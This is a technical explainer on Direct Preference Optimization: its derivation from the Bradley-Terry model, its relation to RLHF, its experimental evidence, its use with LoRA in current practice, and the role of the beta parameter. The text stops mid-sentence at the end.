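# Direct Preference Optimization with LoRA adapters: the loss, the beta parameter and the frozen reference model

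## Background: training language models on preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to get the results of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to build ChatGPT. Practitioners often pair DPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's existing weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

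### Response probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In preference training the usual name for the model is the policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over all possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with, so programs use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over the $T$ tokens of the response:

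$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. Longer responses have much lower log-probabilities. If every token in a 200-token response has probability 0.5, the log-probability is about −139, or a probability of roughly $10^{-60}$. Such a figure is useful mainly for comparison with the one a different model gives the same response.

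Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token of existing text. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, such a model continues a prompt instead of answering it. To correct this, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a collection of prompts with good responses and adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of those responses, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the collection. For the three-token response above, this loss is 2.41.

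Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cannot mark a response as bad. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to recognise it, but not to repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Rafailov and colleagues also note that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert response, which is another reason to train on comparisons.

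### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* gives an example about the weather in San Francisco. The chosen response gives the day's expected high and low temperatures, while the rejected one only describes the weather as not particularly cold. Neither response is false, so the pair teaches the model to prefer detail.

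To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. RLHF and DPO normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden reward score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

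The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so people would pick the higher-scoring response about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 gives 0.95. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Adding the same amount to both scores therefore doesn't change the prediction. The derivation of the DPO loss uses this property with an amount that depends only on the prompt.

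This assumption is strong because a single score per response cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also puts all annotators on one scale. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that training can then favour the majority's preferences and neglect minority viewpoints.

### KL divergence and its direction

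Training on preferences needs a brake, because a policy that moves too far from its starting point can lose fluency and variety. The standard brake is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this setting it compares the policy with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the result of SFT:

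$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the log-ratio of a response. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ denotes an average over responses drawn from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, and training might move the policy's probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is then 0.64 when averaged over the policy's responses and 1.61 when averaged over the reference's. If the policy gave the less likely response zero probability, the first value would rise only to 0.69, but the second would become infinite.

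RLHF averages its divergence penalty over the policy's responses. The penalty is modest if the policy stops producing some of what the reference would write, but heavy if it produces text that the reference would almost never write. The penalty also discourages collapse onto a single response. A policy that always returned the same 200-token response, with a reference log-probability of −139, would have a divergence of 139. Estimating the average adds computation because the policy changes throughout training, so new responses must be generated continually.

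### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The RLHF pipeline begins with SFT. Developers then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number. They train it by minimising the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the observed choices:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point below.

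With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the policy to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The sum runs over all possible responses and gives the policy's average reward. The positive number $\beta$ (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. Training maximises the average of $J$ over a collection of prompts. Suppose a response has a reward of 2, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy's log-probability is 5 higher than the reference's. The net reward is then $2 - 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange responses that score well.

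Most of the difficulty in 2023 came from the RL stage. Generated text consists of discrete tokens, so developers could not simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's weights. They normally used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that generates responses, scores them and makes limited updates to the policy. Liu and colleagues note that PPO also needs a critic, a model that estimates expected reward. A straightforward implementation involves four large networks (policy, reference, reward model and critic) and generates text inside the training loop. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of this pipeline, and most supposedly aligned open models had only been through SFT.

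DPO keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-penalised objective, but drops the separate reward model, the critic and text generation during training. The policy and the frozen reference each compute log-probabilities for the two responses in a pair, and a logistic loss compares them. In their original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO, and matched or improved on PPO's response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. They used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which were small even at the time.

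Model developers took some months to adopt DPO. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the delay to the search for suitable data and workable settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β demonstrated the method in October 2023. Later models trained with DPO or a variant of it include Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B.

### DPO in current practice

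By 2026, DPO was usually one stage in a longer sequence. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and RL as the three typical components of post-training, the work that developers do on a model after pretraining. Developers' own reports bear this out, although they differ on the order. The makers of the Olmo 3 Think models, whose data and code are public, applied SFT, then DPO, then RL. The scores that *Olmo 3* (2025) gives for the 32-billion-parameter model show what each stage contributed:

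| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO brought the largest single gain in programming and chat. It lowered the score for following precise instructions by more than the team's estimate of run-to-run noise, but RL then raised it above its pre-DPO level. Longer RL erased all of the gain in chat.

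The Olmo team built its DPO preference pairs from the outputs of two models rather than from human preferences. Further SFT on reasoning text from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, had made the team's own model worse, so they used that text as the chosen responses and took the rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. They assumed that the larger model wrote the better response in each pair, and they report that DPO on these pairs still produced gains.

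Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied DPO after RL when training Apertus 1.5, a family of open Swiss models. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses during training and a judge model picks the best and worst for each prompt. Applying online DPO directly to the 70-billion-parameter model led to short, brittle responses, so the team first ran ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. Preference training raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. These gains may look somewhat better than they would on fresh tests, because teams consult development benchmarks while they tune a recipe.

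*Ministral 3* (2026) also reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or DPO on a fixed dataset. However, online DPO requires generating responses during training and a model to score them, both of which the original method avoided. DPO on a fixed dataset is still used, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes running it directly after SFT.

RL now dominates where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Developers call this RL with verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that goes straight from SFT to this kind of RL, since every training prompt has an unambiguous automatic check. The 2023 case for DPO is weaker here because the program replaces the reward model, and newer algorithms such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) work without a critic. Generating the responses still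 takes a lot of compute. The Olmo team used 8 computing nodes for RL training and another 20 to generate text.

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, hypothesizes that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering capacity for methods that can produce better models. Leading laboratories publish few details of their training recipes, so outsiders cannot easily test this.

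Support for DPO is similarly mixed among hosted services, which let customers fine-tune a provider's model without handling its weights. OpenAI's guide still documents DPO, but the company is closing its fine-tuning platform. Under OpenAI's timetable, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Google still offers DPO. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its example and includes a setting for the size of the adapter, the small set of weights that training adds to the model. AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* covers Amazon's first-generation Nova models, for which customers can train either all the weights or LoRA adapters. AWS advises that LoRA is sufficient for most uses. For the newer Nova 2 models, AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova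 models on SageMaker AI* lists SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning among the supported techniques and does not mention DPO.

Researchers with small budgets often start from a model that someone else has already trained to follow instructions, and they may have a few thousand comparisons and little hardware. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on writing assistance for mental health support, is a typical case. Its developers took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ran SFT with LoRA on responses from online peer support, and then ran DPO with a new LoRA adapter, using the open-source library TRL. They did not need to train a separate reward model or update all 7 billion weights.

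## How the DPO loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model

DPO uses algebra to remove the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. Earlier reinforcement learning research had established a formula for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective $J(\pi)$ for any given reward. Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which gives a loss that contains only the probabilities of the policy and the reference model.

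### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt and any reward function $r$. Because the prompt stays fixed, the next few formulas leave it out and write $\pi(y)$ for $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into one sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Next, take $-\beta$ outside the sum and write $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, so that everything fits inside one logarithm:

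$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}$$

The sum resembles a KL divergence, but the values in the denominator need not add up to 1. Their total is the partition function, $Z$, and dividing by it produces a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

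The denominator in the objective therefore equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. Since $Z$ does not depend on the response, it comes out of the sum as a constant:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, so the best policy is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses the inequality $\log u \le u - 1$, which is an equality only at $u = 1$. Summing over the responses to which $\pi$ gives some probability,

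$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y \big(\pi^*(y) - \pi(y)\big) \;\le\; 0$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Any other policy $\pi$ has an objective value lower by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factors are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and 1, so $Z$ is 4.19 and the optimal probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. This policy scores 0.717 on the objective. A policy that always gave the better response would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.347, for a score of 0.653. The reference scores 0.5.

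$Z$ is easy to compute when there are only two possible responses, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens. Summing over all of them is infeasible, so even with a perfect reward function, nobody could use the formula directly to calculate the optimal probabilities.

### From the policy back to the reward

DPO runs the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

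$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The partition function is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

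Up to this point the argument is an identity about the true reward and its optimal policy, both of them unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. This is ordinary maximum likelihood. It amounts to minimising the negative log-probability of each recorded preference, averaged over the dataset. With the prompt written out again, the DPO loss for one pair is

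$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta\,\Big[\, \underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{log-ratio of the chosen response}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{log-ratio of the rejected response}} \,\Big] \Big)$$

The difference in square brackets is the margin.

RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, except that a separate network supplies the scores. In DPO the score of a response is its implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. DPO thus fits a reward model whose optimal policy is the network being trained, so it needs no reinforcement learning step. Lambert notes that people often misunderstand this because DPO appears to train only a policy.

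For one pair with margin $m$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. Suppose many people label the pair and a fraction $p$ of them prefer $y_w$. The average loss over their labels is $-p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives a margin of about 4.05. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, as is common, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows.

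The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which people pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each choice depends only on differences in reward, so $Z$ cancels again. According to Lambert, practitioners use this version far less than the pairwise one.

### The gradient and a worked pair

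The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does to the weights. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference's log-probabilities are constants, so for one pair

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta \;\cdot\; \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \;\cdot\; \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

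The bracket sets the direction of the gradient, so a descent step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The two pushes interact, however, and the chosen response can still end up less probable. The middle factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it already separates the pair clearly in the right order. The remaining factor, $\beta$, scales the whole gradient and also affects how fast the weight approaches 0. The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight.

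In one example pair, the reference's log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen response and −38 for the rejected one. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −39 and −41, so the log-ratios are +1 and −3 and the margin is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.3, and the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$. The table shows three other states of the same pair.

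| State of the policy | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Slight improvement | −39.5 | −38.5 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| After some training | −39 | −41 | 4 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| Very large margin | −30 | −68 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| Change in the wrong direction | −42 | −36 | −4 | 0.913 | 0.60 |

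In the "slight improvement" row, the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly because the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define accuracy as how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. They prove that if the average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value any predictor could reach, this accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best achievable. If the loss is 0.01 above that minimum, for example, accuracy is at most about 14 percentage points below the best achievable. The guarantee does not cover the quality of the text the policy generates.

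Even the exact optimum can favour the rejected response. For any pair, the formula for $\pi^*$ implies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the worked pair, the first term on the right is −2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy favours the chosen response only if the reward gap exceeds 0.2, which means that at least 55% of people must prefer it. If 52% do, the gap is 0.08, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response 3.3 times the probability of the chosen one. The substitution in the derivation is still valid in such cases, because it holds whatever sign the left-hand side has, and RLHF has the same optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this shared optimum in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, so their conclusion that the two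 methods pursue the same objective only when the optimum favours every chosen response is too strong. Their analysis does show, usefully for practice, that a falling loss doesn't guarantee that the policy now gives the chosen responses higher probability than the rejected ones, particularly if the reference model gives them much lower probability.

The gradient weight also distinguishes DPO from simpler losses. Liu and colleagues describe SLiC-HF, a method from the same period that penalises the policy unless the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed amount. The gradient weight of its ranking term stays constant until the gap reaches that threshold and then drops to zero, whereas DPO's weight decreases gradually. The SLiC-HF ranking term also doesn't use a reference model.

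Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight. This method, called unlikelihood training, maximises the log-probability of the chosen response and minimises that of the rejected one. They left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless. When asked to summarise a post about a relationship, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" dozens of times. A likely reason is that a log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective always improves if the rejected response becomes less probable. In DPO, the weight has fallen to 0.02 by the time the margin reaches 40, so such a pair barely changes the model. But removing the weight also removes the reference model from training, and either change could have caused the collapse.

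### Which rewards the policy can represent

DPO restricts rewards to the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can still represent all human preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so it is enough to represent one member of each equivalence class.

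**Theorem.** If $\beta > 0$ and the reference model gives every response a positive probability, then every class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one function of the form $\beta\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is a policy.

Subtracting $\beta\log Z$, which depends only on the prompt, from any reward $r$ in the class gives that member. By the rearranged formula above, the result is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $r$'s optimal policy to the reference model. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.717, so the implicit rewards are 0.283 and −0.717, and the gap between them is still 1.

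To show uniqueness, suppose that two rewards in the same class both have the required form, with policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and differ by $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ must be 1, which means $f(x)$ is 0 and the two rewards are the same. In DPO, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 therefore fixes the per-prompt constant, which a conventional reward model leaves undetermined.

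The theorem concerns what a policy can represent. It gives no assurance that training on a finite dataset will find a reward that works on new responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this by training explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same loss. The explicit models computed a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, they identified the preferred response with the following average accuracy:

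| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's deficit on chat to its reliance on particular tokens. An update that raises the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. In a controlled test, they trained models to prefer a few hand-written statements of agreement over statements of disagreement. The implicit reward ranked all the original statements correctly but misranked about 98% of the paraphrases, while the explicit reward made no errors on either. The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, so which reward is more accurate depends on how the test data differ from the training data.

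They also tested the idea that an implicit reward model is worse because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward model reached 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, but the underlying model could not generate a single correct cycle, so it had evidently learned to recognise them without learning to generate them.

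An implicit reward also scored lower than an explicit one on the more recent *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO averaged 55.4, compared with 70.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of similar size. The two models' developers used different training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

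### Assumptions behind the equivalence with RLHF

People often describe DPO as equivalent to RLHF. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, both optimisations fully succeed, and the set of available policies contains the optimum. In practice, the equivalence can fail in several ways.

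The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real network can represent only some of these distributions, and a network trained through adapters can represent even fewer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that, when the policy class is restricted, DPO can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

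Human preferences must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, which requires more than the absence of cycles. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a reward difference of 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2, and people must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 73%, the order A, B, C is still consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. Wills and colleagues measure such departures from the model by adding the log-odds of the preferences around a triangle of responses: A over B, B over C and C over A. The total is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In this example it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They prove that a larger network can remove the error caused by limited capacity but not the error caused by non-zero totals. The same restriction applies to a conventional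 reward model that gives each response a single score.

Finally, the preference data must cover enough of the possible responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that with incomplete coverage, many policies reach the same minimal loss even with infinite data. These policies agree on the relative probabilities of the responses that the data cover, but can differ arbitrarily on other responses.

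*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) constructs an extreme case with three possible responses, of which the reference produces only two. If a DPO policy underestimates the rewards of those two by the same small amount, the margin between them is still exactly right, so the loss is unaffected. With an error of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, however, both probabilities are 9.5% lower than they should be, and the missing probability goes to the third response. Because the reference never produces that response, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite. Real language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so their divergence stays finite, but it can still become very large.

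RLHF is less prone to this problem because its KL penalty rises as soon as the policy starts producing the third response. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference to cover every policy under consideration, meaning that no policy assigns any response a probability above a fixed multiple of the reference's. For RLHF with bounded rewards, covering policies near the reference is enough. Both guarantees assume that the learned reward is accurate on average for the reference's own responses, but in DPO a restricted policy class may prevent this.

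The paper also tests a remedy, HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on newly generated responses. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on summarisation with LoRA, the KL divergence was 69 with DPO and 49 with HyPO, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. DPO's derivation already includes a KL penalty, but adding an explicit penalty on generated text still made a considerable difference in this experiment.

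### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task with a measurable true reward. GPT-2-large received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A pretrained sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to pick the better continuation in each of the six possible pairs, giving 150,000 pairs.

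They then carried out 22 training runs across several methods, varying how far the policy could move from the reference. For DPO they set $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and for PPO they set target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every 100 steps they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. PPO with the true reward had the same objective as DPO and better information, so its lower reward suggests that it did not fully optimise that objective. The result shows that DPO optimised this small problem well, but it is weaker evidence of how the methods compare when both have to learn from human judgements.

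For summarisation, the team fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on Reddit posts, using human preferences that other researchers had collected on summaries from a similar model. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. As the temperature rose, PPO's performance could drop to that of the base model, while DPO's was more stable. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%. The team had barely tuned $\beta$ for DPO.

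The human comparison used the same summarisation models. People preferred DPO's summaries at a temperature of 0.25 to PPO's at 0 in 58% of cases (sample of 272, standard error about 3 percentage points). GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when told to judge only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when told to consider concision as well. The main results use the prompt that included concision because its verdicts were generally closer to those of people. On this comparison, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). A four-point lead in the GPT-4 win rate is therefore modest evidence that DPO's summaries were better.

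For the dialogue experiment, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 170,000 conversations from an Anthropic dataset. They also tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model, so the experiment had no satisfactory PPO baseline. As a rough substitute, they generated 128 responses per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO performed about as well as this compute-intensive procedure and was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses.

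Later comparisons have generally favoured reinforcement learning over DPO. Lambert cites several, including some with controlled data, in which DPO and its variants performed slightly worse. Swamy and colleagues report the same pattern across academic, industrial and open-source studies, and ask why it occurs when the two methods have the same optimum in theory. They find most support for the explanation that, for some tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. On these tasks, a simple reward model is easier to learn from preferences than a good policy, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They do not claim to have ruled out other causes, and the coverage problem that Song and colleagues identified could also contribute.

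## What beta controls

The parameter β has two roles in DPO. In the KL-penalised objective behind the method, it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, which has no penalty term, it only multiplies the margin. The two roles agree at the exact optimum, but real training runs usually stop short of it, so how far the policy moves also depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps.

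### Beta as a temperature

β works like a temperature in the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ by which the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability. A low value concentrates probability on the responses with the highest reward, and a high value leaves the policy close to the reference.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards $r$ of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives 0.5, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.2e^2 \approx 1.48$. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives optimal probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β doubles the exponents and changes the optimal probabilities to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

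| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | <0.01 | <0.01 | >0.99 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

The optimum depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Preference data therefore cannot be used to distinguish a change in reward scale from a change in β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes this explicit by writing DPO's β as $\lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $s$ is the scale of the noise in annotators' judgements. The usual derivation sets $s$ to 1, and a β of 0.1 corresponds to a particular KL penalty only under that convention.

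### Beta as the scale of the margin

DPO receives preferences instead of rewards. If the policy fits a preference probability $p$ exactly, β times the margin equals the log-odds of $p$, so the margin is

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.9$ the log-odds are 2.2, so the policy needs a margin of 2.2 at β = 1, 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. The probability ratio of chosen to rejected must then grow by a factor of 9, about 3.5 billion, or more than $10^{95}$, respectively. The change per token is much smaller. If both responses have 200 tokens and share the change equally, the average token's probability changes by a factor of 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.73 at β = 0.01.

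Most datasets have one label per pair, so no finite margin fits the pair exactly, but β still sets the margin at which the pair stops pulling on the weights. The gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls as follows:

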